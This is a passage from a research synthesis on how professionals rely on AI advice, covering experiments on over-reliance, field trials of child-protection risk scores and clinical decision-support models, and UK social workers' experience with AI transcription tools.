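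In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But as *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out, people also followed less of the correct advice, and their results did not differ significantly from those of people working without AI. Similarly, if a prompt led the social worker with 100 applicants to keep seven of her ten right answers instead of four, but to correct only 12 of her 20 errors instead of 15, she would still score 79.

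Evidence from decisions about individuals is discouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly among people who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking, who might seem to need them most. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found forcing functions to make automation bias worse, and that doctors can develop "alert fatigue".

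Users also tend to dislike these designs. In Buçinca's work, people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, one researcher said that professionals in health care or law may tolerate more inconvenience. That is plausible for a decision to remove a child from their family, but less so for routine work such as writing many care plans a week.

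A gentler version gives users part of the explanation and lets them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. On these tasks, partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better.

### Models that ask questions

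A model can also ask questions and leave the answer to the user. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the British behavioural research company BIT gave 3,793 adults a series of short problems, each designed to provoke a known bias. One group had no model, a second could ask a model for advice, and a third had to consult it. A fourth group had to consult a version that encouraged them to reflect and would not give the answer.

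In one problem, a club has booked a hotel room for a meeting when a library offers a better room for free. People who were told they had made a non-refundable payment of £300 for the hotel kept the booking more often than people who were told the payment was £30. The gap was 29 percentage points without a model and 16 for people who had to consult the model that gave advice. The model that encouraged reflection did not significantly reduce the gap.

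The reflective model also did worse in a problem about a taxi driver choosing a route. After one bad journey on the route that was usually more reliable, many people switched to the other. The bad journey raised the share choosing the less reliable route by 32 percentage points without a model and by 10 with compulsory advice. With the reflective model, the increase was significantly larger than 10 points.

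The questions did make some people's answers to two versions of a moral dilemma more consistent, though consistent answers can still be wrong. In a problem about magazine subscriptions, direct advice strengthened the bias it was meant to reduce, compared with no advice. When BIT took the models away and gave everyone two new problems, the groups did not differ significantly, so nothing suggested that anyone had learned to avoid the biases.

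Of those who started in each group, 94% finished without a model, 70% with compulsory advice and 65% with compulsory reflection. Median completion times rose from about six minutes to nearly ten in both compulsory groups. The people who gave up may have differed from those who stayed, so the comparisons are less reliable than one would expect from an experiment of this size.

BIT's participants were members of the public, and the problems they were given included all the relevant facts. A social worker often lacks a relevant fact, and a question such as "How long does washing take her?" could prompt the worker to go back and find out. BIT tested questions that encourage reflection, so its results provide little evidence about questions that uncover missing information.

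### Explanations and links to source passages

Explanations help people catch mistakes when the explanations make the answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Anyone can check an explanation of why a route through a maze is correct by tracing the route, but there is usually no similarly easy way to check an explanation of why a mother is likely to relapse.

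In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the tool presented its advice. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, so the explanations did not measurably help them spot errors.

Explaining advice with examples may make people more willing to change their answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that after an initial error, people followed correct advice more often if they saw examples than if they saw only the features behind the advice. But people who saw examples also kept fewer of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. Both estimates had wide intervals. A council that shows closed cases beside a recommendation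 should watch for the same pattern, especially as the software may have chosen those cases because they look similar on the surface.

A link to a source passage makes checking easier more directly. In the skin study, the software highlighted the relevant sentences, but doctors who thought they saw support for a wrong answer usually abandoned their own correct answer. The study had no group without citations, so it cannot show whether links helped overall.

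Chanda and colleagues propose three design features to test: flagging weak search results, indicating whether a passage proves the answer or merely covers the same subject, and requiring an explicit check before a doctor changes an answer. The second would be the hardest to build, since a model that could reliably tell proof from relevance would probably have made fewer mistakes already.

Links from a summary to the recording help reviewers catch invented statements more than omissions. If a draft says that the 83-year-old "washes independently", the link may lead to the moment when she says that she washes herself every morning. The social worker hears this and moves on, missing what she says about her hip 20 seconds later because no sentence in the draft links to it.

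### Structured drafts that expose gaps

A form with fixed fields can make some omissions visible. *MedSWFlow* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that uses a language model to draft plans for hospital social workers. The software sorts the referral into set categories, including family context and available resources, and marks missing or unclear information instead of filling it in. It then works through six stages, from assessment to measures of whether the plan worked. The plan must specify who will do each proposed action, for whom and when.

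A similar form for the woman's washing could have separate fields for whether she can wash herself, how long it takes, whether it causes pain and who supplied the information. "Washes independently" would fill only the first field, and a manager who saw "pain: not recorded" would be prompted to ask about pain, which a smooth paragraph would not do.

Mao and colleagues describe the design but do not test whether it changes decisions. A companion study asked experts to assess the plans, which is useful evidence about the drafts but not about what people do with them. A model could also fill in a field wrongly, and the error may look more certain there than it would in a paragraph. A form also exposes only the gaps its designer anticipated, and few forms would have a field for whether a baby's mother still has a key to the grandmother's house.

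The structure would take up staff time. If a form marks 30 items as missing in every case, people will soon learn to ignore the marks, so a council might mark only the missing facts that could change the decision.

### Training

Training is the easiest remedy for organisations to adopt, but trials have not shown how much it protects people from bad advice. The trial of flawed advice could not measure this because all its doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training. The doctors in the trial of warning cues had also had AI training, and the cues still improved their scores.

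Teaching may need to include practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on what AI can and cannot do with exercises in a web application with a chatbot. Junior staff are a sensible group to start with because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, trainees and non-specialists agree with incorrect AI output more often than others do.

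Twenty hours of training for each member of a team of 30 comes to 600 hours, before any refresher courses. Some of that time might be better spent on real cases from the team's own tool, with the errors marked, because staff would then learn which mistakes that tool tends to make. No trial has compared this kind of practice with the training.

### When a check is worth the time

Professionals cannot verify everything, so they need a way to choose. A check is worth making if

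p × d × C > K

where p is the chance that the advice contains an error, d is the chance that the check catches it, C is the cost of the error and K is the cost of the check.

Suppose 5% of a tool's recommendations contain a serious error, a check catches 60% of these errors, and each error takes 20 hours to fix. Each check then saves an expected 0.05 × 0.60 × 20 = 0.6 hours, or 36 minutes, of repair work, so a 15-minute check is worthwhile. Over 100 cases, staff would spend 25 hours checking and save 60 hours by catching three of the five errors.

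With the other figures unchanged, the check saves more time than it takes as long as the error rate is above about 2%. A second check of the same kind would save slightly less time than it takes, even if it caught 60% of the errors the first one missed. After the first check finds nothing, the chance of an error is about 2%, so the expected saving from a second check is just under 15 minutes.

The rule assumes that checks never do harm, but a checker can overturn good advice. If that happened in 2% of the cases where the advice was right, and each mistake again wasted 20 hours, the average loss per case would be 0.95 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.38 hours, or about 23 minutes. The net saving would then be 13 minutes, less than the check takes. A quick check that raises many false doubts can therefore be worse than no check, so staff should confirm a suspected error before they act on it.

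C is the hardest number to estimate. Twenty hours might cover a reassessment and an appeal, but not months in which the woman went without help, or a child's time in foster care. For decisions like these, almost any check with a fair chance of finding an error is worth 15 minutes. The rule is most useful for deciding where to look within a document, since an error about pain when washing could decide the case, while an error in the woman's date of birth is easy to catch and usually does little harm.

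The rule rests on an argument about when checking is worthwhile, and nobody seems to have tested whether professionals who follow it make better decisions. Without the rule, people may do the opposite of what it recommends. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more readily to outputs that are harder to verify. Difficulty raises K and lowers d, which can justify skipping a check but not believing the output. If the decision is serious and nobody can check the advice with reasonable effort, the professional should do the work without it.

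### A procedure for one decision

A social worker who uses a model to help judge the woman's eligibility could take the steps below. Experiments have measured how each step affects people's decisions, mostly doctors' decisions about written cases.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Before opening the advice, write down a provisional answer and the main reason for it. | Tested. Order made no significant difference to doctors' overall scores. |
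| Give the model the facts without the provisional answer. | Argued for. Tests show that a clinician's view steers the model, but not that withholding it improves decisions. |
| Look at any warning about this recommendation, and at how often the tool is wrong. | Tested together in one trial, with a gain. |
| Pick the two or three statements that could change the result, and check each against the recording or the person's own account. | Argued for, from the checking rule. |
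| For each cited passage, ask whether it settles the point or only concerns the same subject. | Argued for. Doctors in the skin study judged the passages, but no group went without. |
| Go through a short list of facts that the decision depends on, and ask the woman about any that are missing. | Argued for. |
| If the advice disagrees with the provisional answer, write down which fact decides between them. | Argued for. Prompts to reflect have had mixed results in experiments. |
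| If the advice agrees, still make the checks above. | Argued for, because agreement can increase trust in a shared mistake. |

Only the first and third steps have been tested in a trial with doctors and a language model, and nobody has tested the whole sequence. The sequence need not take long, because the provisional answer is one sentence and the important statements in an eligibility assessment are usually the ones about pain, time and safety.

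A team could also have a colleague decide a random sample of cases each month from the original recordings, without seeing the model's drafts or the first social worker's decisions. Where the colleague disagrees with a decision that followed the model's advice, the team would review the case and, if necessary, go back to the person. This would uncover some of the cases in which the social worker and the model made the same mistake, which u and r leave out. It would also give the team its own estimate of p, so it could stop checking the things its tool gets right and spend the time on the rest.

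## What happened when working services adopted advice tools

The best field trials in child protection tested risk scores, not language models. A score is a number, usually from 1 to 20, with no reasons or description of the family, and it is the same each time staff look it up. These trials therefore cannot show how a persuasive summary affects a team's judgement. They are more useful for questions that apply to any advice tool, such as whether staff look at it, whether their decisions change, and whether children are safer afterwards. The closest equivalents for language models are studies in Kenyan and Nigerian clinics, where a model commented on health workers' plans for real patients.

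### A risk score in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills report a trial that ran for 17 months from November 2020 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A computer randomly selected the households whose scores the team would see. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports.

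The score predicted a child's chance of entering foster care within two years, which ranged from under 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not take the new report into account. A team member read the report aloud and then looked up the score, and the team talked until everyone agreed. Teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

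Grimon and Mills measured harm with statewide hospital records, which depend less on the agency's own decisions than re-referrals or foster placements do. Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries (p = 0.068), with a 95% confidence interval from about 43% fewer to 2% more. An index of six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children with the worst hospital records fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index or the test of extreme cases, so the evidence that children were safer is good but not conclusive.

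The score also seems to have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black children. Without it, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than another child with a similar score, but with it the rates were about the same. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

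### Why the gain did not come from obeying the score

Teams investigated about 30% of the children overall, and this share hardly varied with the score, whether or not the teams could see it. If they had simply followed the score, they would have investigated more of the children with high scores.

Seeing the score changed which children teams chose to investigate. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the score was hidden and 0.1 above when it was visible. Teams that saw the score were apparently better at telling which high-scoring children could safely be left alone. When teams saw the score, investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated, compared with 6% when it was hidden. Investigators did not normally see the score, so a high score is unlikely to have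 made them look harder.

The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings or custody arrangements in their notes, and more often used words that separate past events from new ones. Each difference was only about four percentage points. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could pay more attention to what had changed. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But the researchers cannot rule out that seeing any number would have reminded teams to think about the family's history.

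They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the score, children would probably have been no safer than they were when teams used it at their discretion. The county would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children. Many high-scoring children had recently had an investigation, so another might have added little. The score predicted placement in care, whereas the teams had to judge whether a visit would help.

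### When decisions did follow the score

A 2026 trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, had a different result. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors had a predictive risk score, the county placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, while little changed for children at lower risk.

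| | Colorado | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4,681 children over 17 months | 4,752 child referrals over 14 months |
| Who saw the score | Teams deciding whether to investigate | Supervisors deciding which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Decisions about the highest-risk children | No increase in investigations | More foster placements and services |
| Later referrals | No significant change | Fewer |
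| Racial gaps | Smaller gap in investigations of low-scoring children | No evidence that gaps widened |

Much of the contrast may come from the difference between the two decisions. A hotline team in Colorado has to decide whether the current allegation meets a legal standard, and a long family history cannot settle that. A supervisor dividing attention among open cases has more freedom to give extra help to the families with the worst outlook, so a risk score is closer to what the supervisor needs to know.

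The fall in later referrals in Northampton County is harder to interpret than the fall in hospital visits in Colorado. The extra services and placements may have protected children, but referrals could also have fallen because children in foster care no longer lived in the homes that teachers or neighbours would have reported. In Colorado, hospital visits for harm fell without a significant change in referrals, so the two measures can diverge. A council that adopts an advice tool should therefore try to measure the tool's effects with records from outside the service.

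### Scores that staff discounted

Recordings of meetings in Douglas, another Colorado county, show that child welfare teams can easily disregard a risk score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed discussions of 207 referrals, some of which came with a score. They found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, the team had planned to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged colleagues to take the unexplained cuts more seriously.

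Staff called scores in the middle of the range "useless", because they had to choose between investigating and closing the case. The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score who were likely to enter care, but nobody discussed it. When a score conflicted with their view, staff usually explained it away. Some explanations were sound, such as that the score did not reflect a recent divorce, but others were guesses about how the model worked. Eiermann and colleagues saw no team question a score that matched its decision, so staff scrutinised scores only when doing so might have led them to correct a mistake.

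Scores seem to have mattered more in the trial by Grimon and Mills than in Douglas County, perhaps partly because of when teams saw them. Teams in the trial saw the score before the main discussion, while teams in Douglas County had to reach an initial assessment first, which may have made the score easier to dismiss. This is a guess, because the counties differed in other ways and the recordings date from soon after the tool was introduced, but a trial could test it.

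Other studies also find small effects. In a western American county, a technical fault meant that screening teams could see scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this fault to compare about 130,000 observations. With scores available, teams investigated fewer low-risk referrals and assigned more of the rest to a less intrusive track. Decisions about higher-risk referrals did not change. The effects faded after the first months, so a trial that ended early would have made the tool look better than it was.

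In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) found that using risk scores during investigations reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment by about 1% across 121 counties in eight states. The reduction was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Hispanic and Black children. It could reflect fewer mistaken findings or more missed harm, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

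### Defaults and overrides in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a score to screen neglect referrals since August 2016. The score's first version predicted re-referral and removal from home. The county's human services department wrote in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions dropped re-referral because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

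Unlike the Colorado tools, the Allegheny tool turns its highest scores into a recommendation. It sets the decision to "investigate" by default, and a supervisor can override that default. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared referrals before and after the county adopted the tool. Before adoption, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral about a Black child than one about a White child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the gap in removals from home within three months by 1.7 points, or nearly half.

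Most of the change came from high-risk referrals, where the default usually applied. Differences between individual workers also shrank, which suggests that the tool made decisions more consistent. A default may therefore influence staff more than a number does, and a language model that writes "recommend investigation" is more like the default. The tool was not assigned at random, however, so something else that affected Black and White families differently in 2016 could explain part of the result. This is less likely for removals, because the researchers found a similar effect when they used allegations that the county must always investigate as a comparison group. Vaithianathan led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial and co-wrote this study and the one on morning and afternoon sessions, so evaluations by other teams would be valuable.

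Staff in Allegheny have also caught some of the tool's mistakes. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) studied this period and, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues' summary, found that workers overrode the score more often when it was wrong. The staff could look up the family's records themselves, so they had a way to notice when a score did not match them. A social worker who knows a family only through a model's summary could not make this check.

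*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers made decisions closer to the score than senior workers did, and that senior workers investigated far more referrals. Newer staff may have deferred too much, or senior staff may have ignored useful information. Cheng and colleagues (2022) interviewed workers and compared their decisions with those the score alone would have produced. Haim and Vaithianathan cite this work as evidence that staff deliberately soften a tool's effects. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is theoretical, because the county never intended the score to be used alone.

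### AI Consult in Nairobi

The largest field studies of a language model's advice come from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the record as the officer fills it in. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell marks optional advice, and a red alert stays on screen until the officer acknowledges it. The officer can then change the plan or keep it.

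Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

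At first, clinicians often ignored the alerts. The software ran silently for clinicians without access, so Penda could count the alerts they would have seen. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left serious problems uncorrected almost as often as those without it. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they ranked against their peers. The share of uncorrected problems fell substantially. The share of the AI group's visits that triggered a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. Clinicians may have learned to give better care, or to write notes that did not trigger alerts.

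Researchers from Kenya and Britain, with three Penda staff who had worked on the 2025 study, then ran a randomised trial with patients' health as the main outcome. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the work, calls it one of the world's first such trials of generative AI. The trial, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

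Those raw figures seem to favour the control group, but the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and only 9% of the control group's. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (95% confidence interval: 45% lower to 8% higher). The tool may have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused up to one. The trial therefore did not show that patients did better with the tool, though its results make a large benefit or a large increase in treatment failure unlikely.

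This is consistent with the earlier drop in errors. The figures in the 2025 study imply that doctors found a treatment error in more than half of the control group's visits, yet about 98% of patients in the trial had no treatment failure. Most errors that reviewers find in notes evidently do not make patients noticeably worse within two weeks. If failures fell by the same 13% as treatment errors, the rate would drop from 20 per 1,000 patients to between 17 and 18, too small a change for this trial to detect. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial measuring hospital admissions and deaths might need more than 100,000 patients.

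The comparison may also understate the tool's effect. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended in the same network, so some control clinicians had probably used AI Consult and may have kept what they learned. The 14-day limit also misses benefits that take longer to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. She credits the tool with leading her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. A two-week average would hardly reflect a single case like this, even though it matters a great deal to the family.

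### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

Experts in the trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 20% in full and 57% in part, and rejected 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. Clinicians followed part of the advice in at least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses, even if every full acceptance and every outright rejection was unjustified. Under-reliance can mean following only the easier part of a recommendation, which a count of acceptances and rejections would miss.

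However, the experts worked from the records, and a clinician may have had a good reason that nobody wrote down, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for a medicine. A study in Kano, Nigeria, shows how much difference seeing the patient can make.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested a similar tool with 660 patients at two clinics. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after reading a model's feedback. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient without seeing either version of the plan, and afterwards compared the two. In the 491 most reliable comparisons, the doctor did not know which version the model had influenced. Three academic doctors also judged some of the plans, but only from the written notes.

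The academic doctors preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The feedback also had mixed effects on laboratory testing, leading health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. A model can evidently make a plan look more complete and more consistent with the notes without making it suit the patient better. The same could happen with the 83-year-old woman's care assessment. Like the academic doctors, a manager who reads a well-organised draft is judging it on paper, and only someone who has visited her can tell whether it describes her properly.

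The health workers were poor at choosing between good and bad suggestions. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and these were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's choice as towards it. The health workers followed about a third of them, and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. They still found the feedback very helpful. Because the doctors provided all the treatment, the study cannot show whether the advice would have changed patients' health.

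These results should make readers cautious about the improved notes in Nairobi, where nobody examined the patients a second time. But they do not invalidate the Nairobi findings, because the two tools gave different feedback to staff with different training, and Penda had spent more than a year adapting AI Consult to its clinics.

### Why field results can look better than written cases

Nothing in Nairobi was as alarming as the drop in doctors' scores in the vignette trial of flawed advice, partly because serious errors were much rarer. The experts rated 4.2% of the red alerts as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, while half of the cases in the vignette trial contained planted errors. If each bad alert did as much damage as a planted error, which lowered doctors' scores by roughly 28 points, the average loss would be only about 1.2 points. The few people who receive the bad advice could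 still be seriously harmed.

Penda also adapted the tool to its clinicians' work, whereas participants in a vignette trial usually get a general chatbot and an hour to use it. Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them. The final version checks each part of the record as soon as the clinician moves on from it, and after a redesign it answered in under three seconds on average. Early versions gave so many red alerts about incomplete histories that Penda relaxed the threshold. Penda also stopped the tool from suggesting tests that its clinics could not do.

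Staff in real services have information that the tool lacks. In Colorado this was by design, as the score covered the family's history and the team assessed the new report. The team knew what the score left out, so they could more easily see what their own judgement should add. A language model that summarises the whole file makes this division less clear, because it processes the history and the new report together and its reply doesn't show which facts it overlooked.

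With AI Consult, the clinician examines the patient and writes a plan before the model comments. With most of the tools that councils use, the model writes a draft and the social worker corrects it, so the Kenyan results are weak evidence of how safely social workers can rely on those drafts. A council could test this by adapting the design of the Colorado trial. It would randomly give some teams a model's summary with the original file and others only the file, then track what happened to the people concerned. The Colorado trial followed 4,681 children and its result on injuries was still uncertain, so the council's trial would probably need at least several thousand people.

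## What practitioners report and what went wrong in known cases

Most of the evidence about language models in British social work comes from asking staff about them. Interviews can reveal problems that nobody designed a trial to measure, and one well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible, but neither can show how often such problems occur.

### What social workers told interviewers

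In February 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published *Scribe and prejudice?*, a study of AI tools that transcribe and summarise social workers' conversations. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on their rights to adult social care. Almost all the social workers reported meaningful benefits, and many said they had saved time, though Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* adds that the benefits were uneven.

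Some also described serious errors. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) describes an AI-generated summary that falsely stated that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts. Such an error could lead to an urgent mental health referral or count against a parent in a care case.

The social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote, but disagreed about how accurate the tools were, how much oversight the tools needed, and when it was appropriate to use them. Two social workers with the same software and the same formal duty could therefore give a draft very different amounts of attention. If an error gets through, the social worker could face "professional or legal repercussions", according to Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

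Suppliers have less reason to prevent errors if somebody else takes the blame for them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised British law for leaving developers too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. With a transcription tool, that depends on the error. Only the supplier can stop the software from inserting likely words where nobody spoke, but a social worker who heard an 83-year-old describe her hip pain is better placed to notice if the transcript misreports it.

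### What the time savings measure

In an earlier evaluation, Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute, an AI research body, studied how 91 staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden used Magic Notes between April and September 2024, and interviewed 11 of them, including six social workers. Magic Notes records a meeting and drafts a transcript, a summary and suggested actions. Beam, which makes the tool, commissioned the research. Staff gave Magic Notes an average rating of 4.26 out of 5, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*.

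Several interviewees said they could pay more attention to people because they no longer had to take notes. A social worker with ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis said the tool at least halved the time an assessment took. Gains like these are valuable, and an average across all staff would not show them.

The best-known figures come from Swindon council's pilot of Magic Notes, which ran from April to July 2024. In November 2026, the Department of Health and Social Care publicised a 63% reduction in administrative time. This figure is probably based on the fall in write-up time from four hours to 1.5 hours, a 62.5% reduction. The department put the average assessment conversation during the pilot at 30 minutes, but Community Care reported 35. Ealing council, which also uses Magic Notes, calculated that its adult social care staff spent 44% to 50% less time on administration.

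None of these figures measures the quality of a decision. A draft that reads "washes independently" and omits the pain takes no longer to produce than one that includes it. It may save the manager time because it raises no questions, and that would count as a success in a time study.

Careful checking also reduces the time saved. Suppose a write-up used to take a social worker four hours, and she now finishes it in 90 minutes by reading through the draft and correcting what looks wrong. She saves 150 minutes. If she also plays back the whole 35-minute conversation, she saves only 115. A council that judged its staff by time saved would rate her higher if she skipped the recording.

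The time saved could still improve decisions if staff spent it well. One of the Turing interviewees was seeing more people, more often. Parker (2026), in an Ada Lovelace Institute article also called *Scribe and prejudice*, writes that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care. The British Association of Social Workers has asked whether the time will go into relationships with people or into bigger caseloads. Figures on minutes saved don't show which, but a council could find out by recording visits and cases per social worker before and after it adopts a tool.

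High ratings from staff are also weak evidence that a model improves decisions. Health workers in the Nigerian clinics found a model's feedback very helpful, but they were only slightly better than chance at telling which suggestions to follow.

### Errors that nobody notices

The Turing interviewees reported misspelt names, repetition and assumptions about people's needs. One said of the tool, "Sometimes it can add in detail based on what's not been discussed." It also left out information from meetings about several clients. These accounts are useful for deciding what to check, but they include only errors that somebody noticed.

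The errors people notice may be quite different from those they miss. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 assessments. Fifty contain an invented statement, and another 50 omit something important. Staff find most of the inventions, because a false sentence is there on the page to read, but few of the omissions:

| Type of error | In the drafts | Staff notice | Left in the final record |
|---|---|---|---|
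| Invented statement | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Important omission | 50 | 10 | 40 |

An interviewer who asked these staff about errors would conclude that the tool mainly invents things, although four in five of the errors remaining in the final records would be omissions. Staff who check less will also notice fewer errors, so they may rate the tool as more accurate.

A council can estimate what staff miss by having two people separately compare a sample of drafts with the recordings. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second person found half of the first person's errors. If that person finds half of all errors, the total is about 15 / 0.5 = 30. In general:

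estimated total = (errors found by A × errors found by B) / errors found by both

The two people found 25 different errors between them, so about five remain. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that one person is no more likely to find an error if the other has found it. In practice, some errors are hard for everyone to find, which makes the estimate too low. To catch omissions, both people should listen to the recording and list the important facts before they read the draft.

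Health services have similar problems. Healthwatch England, the national body that represents patients, found that AI scribes had recorded the wrong drugs and diagnoses (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). Twenty-seven scribes were in use, and none was regulated as a medical device. A wrong drug name is one of the easier errors to catch because a patient or pharmacist may spot it, but there is no such second reader to notice a missing remark about how long washing takes.

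### When the recording no longer exists

If a parent disputes a note, the recording is the best evidence of what they said. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warned in September 2026 that some transcription tools delete recordings within 30 days by default. The statutory time limit for care proceedings in England is 26 weeks, so a recording from the start of a case could be deleted months before the final hearing.

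Lefley gives the example of a council that relies on a parent's suicidal thoughts as evidence that a child is at risk. If the parent denies mentioning such thoughts and the recording no longer exists, the court has to choose between the parent's memory and the social worker's, which the AI-generated note may have influenced. Without the recording, a dishonest parent can also claim more easily that an accurate note is an AI error.

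Courts also had to deal with disputes about what was said during a visit when social workers wrote notes by hand, since most visits were not recorded. But a handwritten note records what the social worker believed they heard. When the audio is poor or there is a long silence, a transcription tool can add words that neither person said or heard, and the resulting document looks like a direct record.

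Hilborne reports Lefley's point that the police and the Crown Prosecution Service, in their joint procedure, stress keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it in criminal cases. Doing this in social care would mean storing long recordings of conversations in people's homes, many of which no court would ever need. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, regulators and people with experience of care to set the standard together. In the meantime, a social worker could check the few statements most likely to matter in court against the recording while it still exists, and note that they did so.

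### Writing as part of thinking

Some social workers object to AI drafts even when the drafts are accurate, because they think writing a note helps them understand the case. To write about the 83-year-old's washing, a social worker has to remember what she said, decide which parts matter and connect them to the eligibility test. While writing, they may realise they never asked how long the pain lasts. Someone editing an AI draft can approve each sentence without doing any of this.

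The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it in social work. Research in schools offers some indirect support. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) combined 56 experiments and found that writing about a subject improved pupils' learning by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. The gain is modest, and learning a school subject is different from judging whether a family can keep a child safe.

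In one trial, doctors who wrote down their own assessment before seeing a model's analysis scored no better than those who saw the analysis from the start. But both groups had to write their own final answers, so the trial did not compare writing an answer with editing one drafted by the model.

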